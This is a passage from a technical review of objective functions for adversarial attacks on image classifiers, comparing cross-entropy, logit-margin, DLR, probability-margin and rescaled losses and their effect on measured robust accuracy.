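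In the three-class linear model from Robey and colleagues, this test would show that the objective is the problem. Gradient ascent from the diagonal perturbation moves along the edge of the permitted disc to the cross-entropy maximum, where the model's prediction is correct again.

With no limit on the perturbation, an attack can turn the image into any other image, including one that the model confidently assigns to a different class. If the CE loss on that image exceeds $\ln K$, the input with the highest CE is certain to be adversarial, so an attack that maximizes CE can fail only if its search does not find the maximum.

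*Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2021) uses this test as one of six automatic checks on an evaluation. The test was applied to ten images for each of six published robust models. APGD on CE failed on two to four of the ten images for five models, and on all ten for the sixth. APGD on the DLR loss, a rescaled margin loss, failed about as often. PGD passed the test on an ordinary adversarially trained model. The failures show that the search can get stuck when the perturbation has no size limit, but they don't show that it gets stuck within 8/255.

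Another check tests for convergence by recording the best loss so far at every step and warning if the last ten steps account for at least 1% of the total improvement. Pintor and colleagues examined an ensemble of networks whose robust accuracy was 48% under ten PGD steps. It fell to 0% with 100 steps, so the original figure was due entirely to the short search. The check is uninformative for a ten-step attack, because the last ten steps are the whole run and any improvement triggers the warning. If a longer run passes, its loss has levelled off, though possibly at a low local maximum.

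**Solving small networks exactly.** ReLU networks, whose units replace negative values with zero, are piecewise linear. Exact methods such as mixed-integer programming can determine whether an adversarial example exists for them, but Croce and Hein note in the FAB work that these methods do not scale to large networks. To test the objective, a solver would need to find the highest CE within the budget among correctly classified inputs and among misclassified inputs. CE is not piecewise linear, so the solver would have to bound it with linear pieces. If the correctly classified inputs have the higher maximum, CE is the wrong objective for that image. This would be the cleanest of the four tests, though its results on small networks might not carry over to large ones.

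### Which step the attack returns

An attack may enter a misclassified region and leave it before the run ends. Whether the evaluation counts a success then depends on which step the attack returns. Published algorithms and code use different rules for choosing that step.

| Algorithm | Input returned |
|---|---|
| PGD in the torchattacks library | Last step |
| SDM, published pseudocode | Last step |
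| APGD, published pseudocode | Step with the highest objective value |
| APGD in the torchattacks library | Latest misclassified step, or the original image if there is none |
| PGD as Gowal and colleagues describe it, with 0-1 error | First misclassified step, or the original image if there is none |

The two entries for torchattacks, a Python library of attacks, show that the rule can differ even within one package. Its PGD code never compares the last step with earlier ones. Its APGD code records the highest-loss input, which guides the search, and separately records the latest misclassified input, which it returns. The published APGD pseudocode records only the highest-loss input. Liu and colleagues write that each stage of SDM starts from the best solution of the previous stage, but in their pseudocode it starts from the previous stage's last step.

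Pintor and colleagues use the term "silent success" for a run that finds an adversarial example but returns an input that is not adversarial. They traced the problem to the PGD code in four popular libraries (Foolbox, CleverHans, ART and Torchattacks). In their tests, silent successes affected 23% of images for one defence with a very noisy loss surface and 33% for another. They found none in 100 images for the ordinary adversarially trained model, but that result is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%. Silent successes could therefore account for a substantial part of an incidence of about 2%.

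Liu and colleagues report the step size and number of steps for their PGD baseline but not which step it returns. If it returns the last one, PGD may have found a misclassified input at an earlier step for some of the images they counted. Such a run can contain a misclassified input followed by a correctly classified one with a higher CE, so a tester who records every step can recognise a high-loss non-adversarial example without a second attack. CE still ranks those two inputs in the wrong order, but the evaluation only needs to keep the misclassified one, without changing the objective.

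With CE as the objective, an attack that returns its highest-loss step can also discard an adversarial example and keep a correctly classified input with a higher loss. Keeping any misclassified step corrects the success count, but code that returns the original image after a failure still discards the high-loss input that the attack reached. Measuring how often such inputs occur properly requires recording both a misclassified step, if there was one, and the highest-loss step for every image. The first is needed to decide whether the attack succeeded, and the second to compare with other attacks' successes.

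## When the cross-entropy gradient vanishes or depends on scale

Some attacks on the CE loss stop close to their starting point with the loss still near 0, unlike those that end on a high-loss non-adversarial example. This happens when the model is so confident in the true class that the gradient is tiny or the computer rounds it to zero.

### How confidence shrinks the gradient

Croce and Hein write the gradient of CE with respect to the image as a weighted sum of the gradients of the logits:

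$$\nabla_x \mathrm{CE} = (p_y - 1)\,\nabla_x z_y + \sum_{i \neq y} p_i \,\nabla_x z_i$$

The wrong classes' probabilities add up to $1 - p_y$, so the same gradient can also take this form:

$$\nabla_x \mathrm{CE} = \sum_{i \neq y} p_i \,\nabla_x (z_i - z_y)$$

Each term in the cross-entropy gradient points in the direction that most increases one incorrect class's logit relative to the true class's logit, and is weighted by that incorrect class's probability. If the true class's probability $p_y$ is close to 1, all the weights are close to 0 and so is the gradient, even if small pixel changes strongly affect the logits.

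The weights shrink exponentially as the gap between the top two logits grows. With two classes, the weight is about 0.0067 for a gap of 5, 0.000045 for a gap of 10 and 0.000000002 for a gap of 20. Computers can store these numbers accurately, but every number format has a smallest positive value, and anything well below it becomes exactly zero. *Efficient Loss Function by Minimizing the Detrimental Effect of Floating-point Errors* (Yu and Xu, 2023) gives the gap at which $e^{-\text{gap}}$ becomes zero.

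| Number format | Smallest positive value | Gap at which the weight becomes zero |
|---|---|---|
| Half precision (16 bits) | $2^{-24}$ | 16.64 |
| Single precision (32 bits) | $2^{-149}$ | 103.28 |
| Double precision (64 bits) | $2^{-1074}$ | 744.44 |

Most attacks run in single precision, where the true class's term can disappear at a much smaller logit gap if the software computes its weight as $p_y - 1$. Single-precision numbers just below 1 are about $6 \times 10^{-8}$ apart, so the computer stores $p_y$ as exactly 1 once the gap exceeds about 17. From there up to a gap of 103, the attack still raises the rivals' logits but no longer pushes down the true class's logit, which may rise as well.

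### What sign steps can and cannot fix

Under an $\ell_\infty$ budget, PGD uses only the sign of each gradient entry, so an entry of $10^{-9}$ moves a pixel as far as an entry of 1, and a small gradient does not weaken the attack. But a pixel whose entry has become exactly zero does not move, because the sign of zero is zero. Multiplying the gradient afterwards cannot recover the lost sign, so any repair has to change the logits before the softmax.

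In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) re-examined thirteen published defences, including a detector of adversarial inputs whose developers had run PGD on two objectives. At a budget of 0.1, the attack succeeded 8.5% of the time with cross-entropy and over 32% of the time with the logit margin. Success rates with the two objectives normally differ by a few percentage points, so Tramèr and colleagues inspected the code and found that its PGD neither took the sign of the gradient nor normalised it.

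The length of each step therefore depended on the size of the gradient. The CE gradient was often $10^{-5}$ or less when the model was confident and as much as 1 when the top two classes nearly tied, so attacks that used CE hardly moved the images that the model classified confidently. The gradient of the margin loss tends to vary by no more than a factor of ten. The 8.5% figure reflects this coding choice and is not evidence that CE is a much worse objective when PGD uses sign steps.

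The detector also used this PGD code, counting how many steps an input needed to change class as a measure of its distance from the decision boundary. Because the steps were so uneven, the count was a poor measure of distance, and Tramèr and colleagues think the defence would probably have worked better if it had used the sign of the gradient.

### Same predictions, different robust accuracy

Scaling all the logits by the same positive number keeps their order, so the predictions stay the same, but it changes the probabilities and therefore the CE gradient. Croce and Hein showed this on a CIFAR-10 model by Atzmon and colleagues. They divided its logits by 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 and each time ran 100 steps of PGD on CE with a budget of 0.031 (pixel values range from 0 to 1). With the original logits, almost every gradient entry was exactly zero on correctly classified images, and the attack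 was ineffective. Rescaling alone restored a usable gradient and gave a much more accurate estimate of robustness.

In their results for the full test set, the model classified 81.30% of unmodified images correctly. Six versions of PGD on CE, and APGD, all gave a robust accuracy of 78.94%. PGD on the logit margin lowered it to between 40% and 43%, and AutoAttack to 40.22%. CE therefore overstated robust accuracy by almost 39 percentage points. The seven identical results are themselves a warning sign, because changing the step size normally changes the result at least slightly.

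Yu and Xu measured top-two gaps in the thousands for this model, up to about 25,000. For an image with a gap of 10,000, the four divisors would have the following effect in single precision.

| Logits divided by | Gap after division | CE gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | zero |
| 10 | 1,000 | zero |
| 100 | 100 | barely above zero, with the true class's term lost |
| 1,000 | 10 | usable |

An attack can also avoid the problem by lowering the CE loss for a wrong class $t$ instead of raising it for the true class $y$. When the model is confident in the true class, the gradient of $\log p_t$ is close to $\nabla_x (z_t - z_y)$. *Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods* (2020) compares this method with rescaling on a CIFAR-10 network trained without explicit regularisation. Targeting the second most likely class generally worked best. At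 a budget of 8/255, it raised success rates by up to 11% for the one-step attack FGSM and 4.5% for PGD.

Rescaling the logits was not enough against a defence by Pang and colleagues, which replaces softmax cross-entropy during training. It learns features for each image and predicts the class whose fixed centre is nearest to them. Tramèr and colleagues found that the highest logit was usually near 0 and the others near −200. Dividing the logits by a large constant lowered accuracy under attack only from 24% to 18%, whereas moving the image's features directly towards each wrong class's centre in turn lowered it to under 0.5%. The rescaled attack may have stayed weak because the wrong classes' logits were similar, so cross-entropy would have pushed almost equally towards all of them.

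A defence's code can also cause numerical problems. Tramèr and colleagues describe an ensemble that applied a sigmoid and a logarithm before the softmax, and CE then took another logarithm. When they removed the sigmoid and the first logarithm and switched to the logit margin, accuracy fell below 20%, compared with a reported 57%. Since they changed the code and the objective together, the result doesn't show how much each contributed.

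### Rescaling does not correct the ranking

Dividing the logits lets the attack increase the CE loss again, but a high CE loss still does not guarantee a wrong prediction. At any scale, an input with a CE loss between $\ln 2$ and $\ln K$ may be classified correctly or incorrectly.

Scale does affect how badly CE can misrank two inputs. If an attack multiplies the logits by $\alpha$, the limit on the difference between their original margins changes from $\ln(K-1)$ to

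$$\frac{\ln(K-1)}{\alpha}$$

For ten classes, it falls from about 2.2 to 0.22 if the attack multiplies the logits by 10, and rises to 22 if the attack divides them by 10. Dividing the logits can therefore restore the gradient but make the ranking problem worse.

Scale changes how CE divides weight among the rival classes. If the logits of two rivals trail the true class by 4 and 5, the closer rival gets 73% of the total weight. Multiplying the logits by 10 raises its share to more than 99.9%, and dividing them by 10 lowers it to 52%. Taking the sign of the gradient removes its overall size but not this difference in weighting. At a large scale, CE behaves much like the logit margin until the weights become too small for the number format to represent.

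The three-class linear model from Robey and colleagues shows both effects exactly. With a budget of 0.8, dividing the logits by any number above 1 leaves the cross-entropy maximum at a correctly classified input, while multiplying them by more than about 1.35 moves it to a misclassified one.

*Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* (Hitaj, Pagnotta and colleagues, 2021) reports that multiplying the logits makes attacks on GAIRAT more effective. GAIRAT is a form of adversarial training that gives more weight in the loss to training images that need few PGD steps to change class. Hitaj and colleagues tried scale factors from 0.01 to 100 on CIFAR-10 models, with a perturbation budget of 0.031. The table gives robust accuracy in per cent. PGD-20 is a 20-step attack, and PGD+ uses 40 steps and five restarts.

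| Training method | PGD-20 | PGD-20, logits × 10 | PGD+ | PGD+, logits × 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 46.73 | 52.61 | 46.08 | 49.96 |
| Friendly adversarial training | 46.79 | 68.63 | 45.80 | 69.30 |
| GAIRAT | 53.76 | 43.89 | 50.32 | 43.27 |

GAIRAT appears to be 7 points more robust than plain adversarial training under PGD-20, but it is almost 3 points less robust under the strongest attack on each model. Multiplying the logits weakens the attack on the other two models, so a tester who tried only one scale would be misled about at least one of the three.

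Hitaj and colleagues attribute the drop to a restored gradient and cite Croce and Hein's experiment. But Croce and Hein divided the logits. Multiplying them, as Hitaj and colleagues did, brings the gradient of a confidently classified image closer to zero. More likely, GAIRAT's logits are so close together that ordinary CE pushes towards too many rival classes at once. Even 200 PGD steps with a small step size hardly reduced GAIRAT's accuracy, which is consistent with a problem in the objective. Settling the question would require measuring the model's logits and gradients.

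### A new scale at every step

A fixed factor has to suit every image and every step of the attack. Yu and Xu instead compute the factor from the current logits. Their loss is called MIFPE, short for "minimizing the impact of floating-point errors":

$$L_{\mathrm{MIFPE}} = \mathrm{CE}\left(\frac{T z}{\Delta},\, y\right)$$

Here $\Delta$ is the gap between the top two logits and $T$ is about 1. The attack treats $\Delta$ as a constant when it computes the gradient. Gaps of 10,000 and 0.4 both become 1, so the weight of the top competing class cannot round to zero.

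Yu and Xu ran 100 steps of PGD with momentum and a shrinking step size on 19 CIFAR-10 models. On Atzmon and colleagues' model, robust accuracy was 79.12% with cross-entropy and 40.06% with MIFPE. On the other 18, MIFPE gave robust accuracies 0.86 to 7.58 points lower than cross-entropy did. It also gave lower values than the logit margin on all 19 models, by up to 2.24 points. Its results were within 0.6 points of the lowest known values, which came from ensembles using at least 4,900 steps. MIFPE adds almost no computation because it needs no extra forward or backward passes.

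Their explanation is that rounding distorts the gradient even when it doesn't reduce the gradient to zero. In one test, they held the rescaled gap fixed throughout the attack. The attack was strongest near a gap of 1 and weaker on both sides, and in half precision the calculated rounding error followed the same pattern. But the pattern was similar in single and double precision, except at the large gaps where the attack breaks down, and ordinary PGD gave almost the same accuracy in all three formats. Rounding errors are about 500 million times smaller in double precision than in single precision. If they were the main reason for PGD's failures on this model, switching to double precision should have noticeably improved the attack.

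Weighting is a better explanation for most of the gains than rounding. In the failed CIFAR-10 attack from Liu and colleagues, the true class's logit exceeded class 6's by 0.402, so MIFPE would multiply the logits by about 2.5. This would raise class 6's share of the gradient weight on the wrong classes from 29% to between 55% and 68%. The largest gain on the 18 models, 7.58 points, was on a model whose top two logits differ by less than about 1. Its gradients do not round to zero, and MIFPE enlarges its logits.

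Yu and Xu also traced images on which CE failed and MIFPE succeeded. With CE, the true class's lead fell almost to zero within a few steps but stayed positive. They attribute this to rounding near the decision boundary, but an attack that ends on a high-loss non-adversarial example can show the same pattern. In the three-class linear model, MIFPE can succeed where CE fails even in exact arithmetic. If the attack starts slightly to one side of the original input, CE brings it back to the correctly classified maximum, whereas MIFPE increasingly favours the closer rival and reaches a wrong prediction.

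The MIFPE loss is still an unreliable measure of success. Every correctly classified input has a rescaled margin of exactly −1, however close it is to the boundary. With ten classes and $T = 1$, the loss can be as high as 1.461 for a correct prediction and as low as 1.313 for a wrong one. An attack that uses MIFPE should therefore choose which step to return by checking the prediction or the original margin.

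In July 2025, Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, replaced the fixed $T$ with a value $t^*$ that the attack recomputes at every step. They assume a fixed upper limit on the rounding error, so the relative error is smallest when the weight on the top-two gap is largest. For an image that the model still classifies correctly, $t^*$ maximises

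$$\frac{t}{\Delta}\left(1 - p_y(t)\right)$$

where $p_y(t)$ is the true class's probability after the logits are multiplied by $t/\Delta$. With two classes, the maximum is at about 1.28, close to the value of 1 that Yu and Xu had chosen by experiment. Yu and colleagues use other rules for targeted attacks and for images that the model already misclassifies, but they tested only untargeted attacks.

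The new version, T-MIFPE, lowered robust accuracy by at most 0.19 points compared with MIFPE, and several models showed no change. On the two ImageNet models it did slightly worse, by 0.02 and 0.08 points. Each comparison used a single random seed, so differences this small could be due to chance.

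## Margin losses on logits and on probabilities

Unlike CE, with or without rescaled logits, a margin loss shows by its sign whether the prediction is wrong.

### Three losses that change sign at the decision boundary

Let $r$ be the top rival, the wrong class with the highest logit and therefore the highest probability. The three main margin losses are

$$m = z_r - z_y, \qquad \mathrm{DLR} = \frac{z_r - z_y}{z_{\pi_1} - z_{\pi_3}}, \qquad \mathrm{PM} = p_r - p_y$$

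where $\pi_1$ and $\pi_3$ are the classes with the highest and third-highest logits, counting the true class. The first loss is the logit margin, also called the Carlini-Wagner loss. Croce and Hein introduced the second, the difference of logits ratio (DLR), for use with APGD. The third is the probability margin, which Xie, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks*, use as the objective of their attack.

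DLR divides the logit margin by a positive number, so the two have the same sign unless the top three logits are all equal. For the probability margin, the softmax formula gives

$$p_r - p_y = p_y\left(e^{m} - 1\right)$$

which is positive when $m$ is positive and negative when $m$ is negative. Apart from ties, then, each loss is positive exactly when the model misclassifies the input. The two CIFAR-10 inputs from Liu and colleagues have these values:

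| Loss | Failed attack | Successful attack |
|---|---|---|
| CE | 1.196 | 1.057 |
| Logit margin | −0.402 | +0.503 |
| DLR | −0.36 | +0.13 |
| Probability margin | −0.100 | +0.227 |

CE is higher for the failed attack, while the three margin losses are higher for the successful one. Each margin loss is always higher on an input the model gets wrong than on one it gets right. If the budget contains an adversarial example, the maximum of each margin loss is positive, so a perfect search would find a wrong prediction.

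The three losses can still rank failed inputs differently by how close they are to success. Suppose a ten-class model assigns one input a probability of 14% for the true class, 10% for the top rival and 9.5% for each of the other eight classes. It assigns a second input 48% for the true class and 42% for the top rival. The second input is closer to the boundary by logit margin (−0.13 versus −0.34), but the first is closer by probability margin (−0.04 versus −0.06). The choice of margin loss affects where an attack goes while its inputs have not yet succeeded, which is when it takes most of its steps.

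### Carlini and Wagner's seven objectives

The logit margin became popular because of a comparison by Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*. They wanted to break defensive distillation, a training method that had reduced the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%. Their attack has no fixed budget. It looks for the smallest change that makes the model predict a chosen target class $t$, by minimising

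$$\lVert \delta \rVert + c \cdot f(x + \delta)$$

where $f$ is an objective that should fall to zero or below once the model predicts $t$, and the constant $c$ sets its weight against the size of the change. They tried seven versions of $f$ on 1,000 MNIST cases, with up to 10,000 steps of the Adam optimiser for each of 20 values of $c$. The table gives results for randomly chosen target classes under two methods of keeping pixel values valid. Each cell holds the mean $\ell_2$ change, over successful attacks only, and the success rate.

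| Objective for the target class | Change of variables | Projection |
|---|---|---|
| 1. CE | 4.35; 100% | 4.11; 100% |
| 2. Probability margin | 3.22; 44% | 15.06; 74% |
| 3. Probability margin, smoothed | 3.47; 44% | 15.84; 74% |
| 4. Shortfall of $p_t$ below 0.5 | 4.03; 55% | 7.60; 71% |
| 5. Logarithm of $p_t$ | 3.58; 100% | 3.47; 100% |
| 6. Logit margin | 3.47; 100% | 3.41; 100% |
| 7. Logit margin, smoothed | 3.53; 100% | 3.43; 100% |

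Carlini and Wagner chose the sixth objective, and their attacks then succeeded on every image they tried against distilled networks. In their table, CE never failed, and it needed changes about 20% to 25% larger than the logit margin did. Objectives 2 to 4 had the low success rates and the very large changes. These results don't support their description of CE as the worst of the seven objectives, with a factor of three in quality between best and worst.

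Two of the printed formulas are also wrong. Minimising the first as printed would make the target class less likely, and the fifth takes the logarithm of a number that is never positive. If the fifth should read $-\log(2p_t)$, it is the ordinary CE for the target class minus a constant, which would mean that CE came within 4% of the best objective.

They attribute the poor results to the constant $c$. Along a straight line from the original image to an adversarial one, the target's logit rises almost linearly, so its probability follows an S-shaped curve that is nearly flat at the start. They measured an average gradient of about $2^{-20}$ at the original image and $2^{-1}$ at the nearest adversarial example. A value of $c$ large enough to start the search is therefore far too large later, and the attack stops minimizing the size of the change. For objective 4, the average value of $c$ was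 a million. *Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods* makes a similar point about two small CIFAR-10 networks. The attack with logits succeeds every time on these networks, while versions that use probabilities or CE can stall because the loss is nearly zero.

This is a problem of gradient size. PGD under an $\ell_\infty$ budget has no distance term and no $c$, and it discards the size of the gradient at every step. The 2016 comparison is therefore weak evidence about which objective PGD should use, and the probability margin, which did badly there, does well in the PGD comparisons below.

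### What DLR's denominator does

DLR is unaffected by any change to the logits that adds a constant to all of them or multiplies all of them by a positive number. If each $z_i$ becomes $\alpha z_i + c$, the constant cancels in both differences and the factor cancels in the ratio:

$$\frac{(\alpha z_r + c) - (\alpha z_y + c)}{(\alpha z_{\pi_1} + c) - (\alpha z_{\pi_3} + c)} = \frac{z_r - z_y}{z_{\pi_1} - z_{\pi_3}}$$

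Neither change affects the prediction, so Croce and Hein argue that the loss should ignore both. CE and the logit margin ignore the added constant only, and Croce and Hein warn that extreme rescaling could in principle hide a model's weakness from the logit margin too. With sign steps it would have to be very extreme. Multiplying the logits by $\alpha$ multiplies the gradient of the logit margin by $\alpha$, which changes no signs, and APGD's step-size rule only asks whether the objective has gone up. The two losses must differ mainly for another reason, and the gradient of DLR supplies one. For a correctly classified input, let

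$$\rho = \frac{z_y - z_{\pi_2}}{z_y - z_{\pi_3}}$$

so that DLR equals $-\rho$. Then

$$\nabla_x \mathrm{DLR} = \frac{1}{z_y - z_{\pi_3}}\left(\nabla_x z_{\pi_2} - (1-\rho)\,\nabla_x z_y - \rho\,\nabla_x z_{\pi_3}\right)$$

An attack on DLR raises the top rival's logit and divides the downward push between the logits of the true class and the second-placed rival. Close to the decision boundary, $\rho$ is near 0 and DLR behaves like the logit margin. When the two leading rivals have nearly equal logits, $\rho$ is near 1, and the attack mostly pushes those two logits apart while barely lowering the true class's logit.

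That helps in the three-class linear model from Robey and colleagues, where CE failed because it raised both rivals equally. The first DLR step moves sideways, which breaks the tie between them. Within the budget of 0.8, the DLR maximum is at (0.48, 0.64), where one rival leads the true class by 0.12. The logit margin also works there. Its maximum is on the diagonal, with a lead of 0.13.

DLR also has a flat region. When the true class has the third-largest logit, the numerator and denominator are equal, so the loss is exactly 1 and its gradient is zero. This does not affect a test that counts the first wrong prediction as a success, because the input is already misclassified. DLR needs at least three classes because its denominator uses the third-largest logit.

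### The probability margin as a mix of two cross-entropies

Replacing logits with probabilities is not enough to fix CE. The simplest probability objective is $-p_y$, and its gradient is

$$\nabla_x(-p_y) = p_y \,\nabla_x \mathrm{CE}$$

The factor $p_y$ is positive and the same for every pixel, so the two gradients point in the same direction, and PGD with sign steps takes identical steps on either objective, up to rounding. Replacing an objective with any increasing function of it also leaves the steps unchanged. Liu and colleagues begin their staged attack, SDM, by maximising $-p_y$, which under an $\ell_\infty$ budget amounts to PGD on CE. When $p_y$ is tiny, the gradient of $-p_y$ can round to zero while the CE gradient doesn't, but the model has changed its prediction well before then.

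The remedy has to come from the rival's term. Xie and colleagues relate the probability margin to two cross-entropy losses, the usual one, $\mathrm{CE} = -\log p_y$, and a targeted one, $\log p_r$, which an attack maximises to make the top rival more likely. With $\bar g = \sum_j p_j \nabla_x z_j$ for the probability-weighted average of the logit gradients, the derivative of a probability is $\nabla_x p_i = p_i(\nabla_x z_i - \bar g)$. Hence

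$$\nabla_x \mathrm{PM} = p_r\left(\nabla_x z_r - \bar g\right) + p_y\left(\bar g - \nabla_x z_y\right) = p_r \,\nabla_x \log p_r + p_y\,\nabla_x \mathrm{CE}$$

Adding the two cross-entropies without weights gives $\log p_r - \log p_y = z_r - z_y$, the logit margin. The probability margin combines the same two losses with weights $p_r$ and $p_y$.

The weights change during an attack. If the true class has 95% and the top rival 3%, CE gets 97% of the total weight and the probability margin is very nearly CE. In the failed CIFAR-10 attack the split is 60 to 40. At the decision boundary the weights are equal, and the direction is that of the logit margin. Rearranging the gradient makes this explicit:

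$$\nabla_x \mathrm{PM} = p_r \,\nabla_x m + (p_y - p_r)\,\nabla_x \mathrm{CE}$$

The next table gives the derivative of each of the four losses with respect to the logits at the failed input, scaled so that the positive derivatives add up to 1. Class 1 is the second-placed rival.

| Loss | True class | Class 6 | Class 1 | Other seven classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CE | −1.00 | +0.29 | +0.14 | +0.57 |
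| Probability margin | −1.00 | +0.82 | +0.04 | +0.15 |
| Logit margin | −1.00 | +1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| DLR | −0.64 | +1.00 | −0.36 | 0 |

The probability margin mostly pushes up class 6, but it also pushes up every other rival class a little. The logit margin doesn't push those other classes in either direction, and DLR pushes class 1 down.

The probability margin is computed from probabilities, so, like CE, it is sensitive to the scale of the logits. On a model with logit gaps in the thousands, such as the one by Atzmon and colleagues, the margin's gradient would also round to zero.

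### Comparisons that change only the loss

Croce and Hein compared losses on 43 $\ell_\infty$ models. With APGD, average robust accuracy was 54.00% for CE, 49.46% for the logit margin and 48.53% for DLR. With their best fixed-step version of PGD, the averages were 54.84%, 50.42% and 50.47%, so DLR beats the logit margin on average only with APGD's better step-size rule. They prefer DLR mainly because its failures are milder. Across models and step sizes, the logit margin was up to 21 points worse than DLR and never more than 5 points better.

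The gain over CE varies widely between models, which the averages don't show. The published tables include results for both APGD on CE and APGD on untargeted DLR for 24 of the CIFAR-10 models, all tested at 8/255. DLR gives a lower robust accuracy on 16 of them. The gap is 8 points or more on seven of those, and on one model robust accuracy is 89.48% with CE and 0.49% with DLR. On the other eight models, CE gives the lower robust accuracy, by 0.1 to 1.9 points, even though DLR had five restarts and CE a single run. One of the eight is the adversarially trained model by Mądry and colleagues, at 44.75% for CE and 46.03% for DLR. Switching from CE to DLR therefore strengthens the attack greatly against a minority of defences, several of which leave CE with almost no usable gradient, but it can make the attack slightly weaker against an ordinary adversarially trained model.

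Xie and colleagues ran the comparison on 29 newer models from the top of RobustBench, a public ranking of robust classifiers. They gave every attack 100 steps, with a budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and 4/255 on ImageNet. On all 29 models, the probability margin gave a robust accuracy 0.03 to 1.56 points below the lowest obtained with CE, DLR or the logit margin. With APGD, the average reduction on the 11 ImageNet models is 1.22 points. Averages calculated from the robust accuracies in their table are about 0.5 points on CIFAR-100 and 0.2 on CIFAR-10.

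The gains grow with the number of classes, as one would expect if these losses differ mainly in how they handle the many minor rivals. But the ImageNet models also differ from the others in architecture and budget, so the trend is only suggestive. The table gives robust accuracy in per cent under PGD for five of the models. It also includes results for MIFPE, the rescaled CE loss from Yu and Xu, which Xie and colleagues list separately.

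| Model | CE | DLR | Logit margin | Probability margin | MIFPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-70-16 | 73.60 | 71.61 | 71.56 | 71.34 | 70.82 |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-70-16 | 48.19 | 43.93 | 43.90 | 43.66 | 43.03 |
| ImageNet, Swin-L | 59.47 | 59.80 | 59.31 | 57.97 | 57.58 |
| ImageNet, ConvNeXt-L | 58.42 | 59.17 | 58.63 | 57.24 | 56.69 |
| ImageNet, mixed classifier | 67.55 | 61.05 | 59.79 | 59.20 | 62.53 |

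CE beats DLR on eight of the 11 ImageNet models, including Swin-L, where the gap is a third of a point. It also beats the logit margin on three. This is surprising because ImageNet has the widest range of CE values that leave the prediction open, so a loss whose sign shows whether the input is misclassified might have been expected to help most there. DLR's denominator may be the cause. With 1,000 classes, the two highest wrong-class logits are probably often close together, and much of DLR's downward push then goes to the second of them.

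Under PGD, MIFPE gives a lower robust accuracy than the probability margin on 28 of the 29 models, by 0.3 to 0.8 points. The exception is the mixed classifier, where MIFPE's robust accuracy is 3.3 points higher. MIFPE is a form of CE, and it usually guides the search better than the probability margin, even though only the margin's value determines whether the prediction is wrong. This is probably because MIFPE's rescaling gives extra weight to the leading rival class when the top two logits are close. The claim that the probability margin is the best single loss holds only against the three losses in the main comparison.

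Xie and colleagues also tested five of the ImageNet models on CC1M, a million captioned web images that they filtered. These images have no ImageNet labels, so they counted how often the attack left the model's original prediction unchanged. For Swin-L, this happened on 20.66% of images with CE, 19.06% with the logit margin and 17.38% with the probability margin. For ConvNeXt-L, CE again did slightly better, at 20.26%, than DLR at 20.9% and the logit margin at 20.3%.

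### How an attack with the right objective still fails

The guarantee for a margin loss applies to its maximum within the budget, which PGD may not reach. One reason is that the wrong class with the highest logit can change during the attack. The gradient of the logit margin includes no other wrong class, even if the current one can't overtake the true class within the budget and another could.

A model with two input values and three classes is enough to produce this failure. Let the true class have a constant logit of 0, and let the logits of rivals A and B depend on the perturbation $(\eta_1, \eta_2)$ as follows:

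$$z_A = -1 + 0.8\,\eta_1, \qquad z_B = -1.5 + 2\,\eta_2$$

Each input value may change by at most 1. Rival A starts closer but can only reach −0.2. Rival B starts further back and can reach 0.5, which would make the prediction wrong. PGD with small sign steps from the original input ends in these places:

| Loss | End of the run | Highest rival logit | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit margin | (1, 0) | −0.2 (A) | correct |
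| DLR | (1, −1) | −0.2 (A) | correct |
| CE | (1, 1) | 0.5 (B) | wrong |
| Probability margin | wrong once both changes pass 0.75 | above 0 (B) | wrong |

The logit margin has no gradient with respect to $\eta_2$ as long as A leads, so the attack never changes $\eta_2$, the input value that matters. DLR lowers the logit of B further. CE raises the logits of both rivals, which is an advantage here. The probability margin has a small gradient that raises the logit of B, and because sign steps ignore the size of each gradient entry, it moves the input as far as a large gradient would.

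In this model, 37.5% of the possible starting points put B in the lead, so an attack on the logit margin from a random start succeeds 37.5% of the time. With five random starts, at least one succeeds about 90% of the time. Carlini and Wagner also used multiple random starting points, because gradient descent can stop at a poor local optimum. A tester can also target each rival class separately, for example with a targeted version of DLR, so that reaching a class doesn't depend on that class first taking the lead.

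In real networks, the logits are not linear, and a margin loss can have many local maxima at which the prediction is still correct. The gradients of the two logits can also differ so much in size that one dominates the other, a condition called imbalanced gradients. This is one reason Xie and colleagues build the probability margin into a two-stage attack.

Their results give a minimum for how often the search fails. On the 29 models, robust accuracy is 0.63 to 1.43 points higher under PGD on the probability margin than under AutoAttack. Each image that accounts for this difference has an adversarial example within the budget, so the highest probability margin within the budget is positive and PGD did not find it. AutoAttack uses about 4,900 steps and PGD uses 100, so a longer PGD run on the same loss might find adversarial examples for some of these images.

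Liu and colleagues go further and argue that maximising the probability margin directly tends to trap an attack in local optima. They infer this from the angle between the direction that lowers the true class's probability and the direction that raises the probability of the most probable other class. But partial agreement between these directions doesn't by itself create local optima, and the probability margin beat CE on all 29 models, which shows that maximising it directly can work well.

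An ablation by Xie and colleagues also suggests that the exact position of the zero point matters little. They replaced the loss with $\beta p_r - p_y$ and varied $\beta$ from 0.5 to 1.5 on six models. When $\beta$ is below 1, the loss can be negative for an input that the model already gets wrong. Even so, plain PGD did slightly better with $\beta = 0.75$ than with $\beta = 1$ on five of the models, by at most 0.13 points, and equally well on the sixth. Over the whole range of $\beta$, robust accuracy varied by less than 0.6 points on every model. The attack follows only the direction of the gradient, which changes little when $\beta$ changes moderately.

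### What speaks for cross-entropy

Ozbulak, Gasparyan and colleagues (2020) give the strongest published defence of CE on efficiency grounds in *Perturbation Analysis of Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks*. They ran targeted attacks on an undefended ImageNet ResNet-50 and produced 1,000 adversarial examples with each of four kinds of update. In one experiment they multiplied every gradient by the same constant, and in the other they rescaled each step so that all attacks added the same total change per step. The table gives the mean number of steps until the model predicted the target class.

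| Update | Same multiplier | Same change per step |
|---|---|---|
| CE gradient | 114 | 55 |
| Sign of the CE gradient | 80 | 116 |
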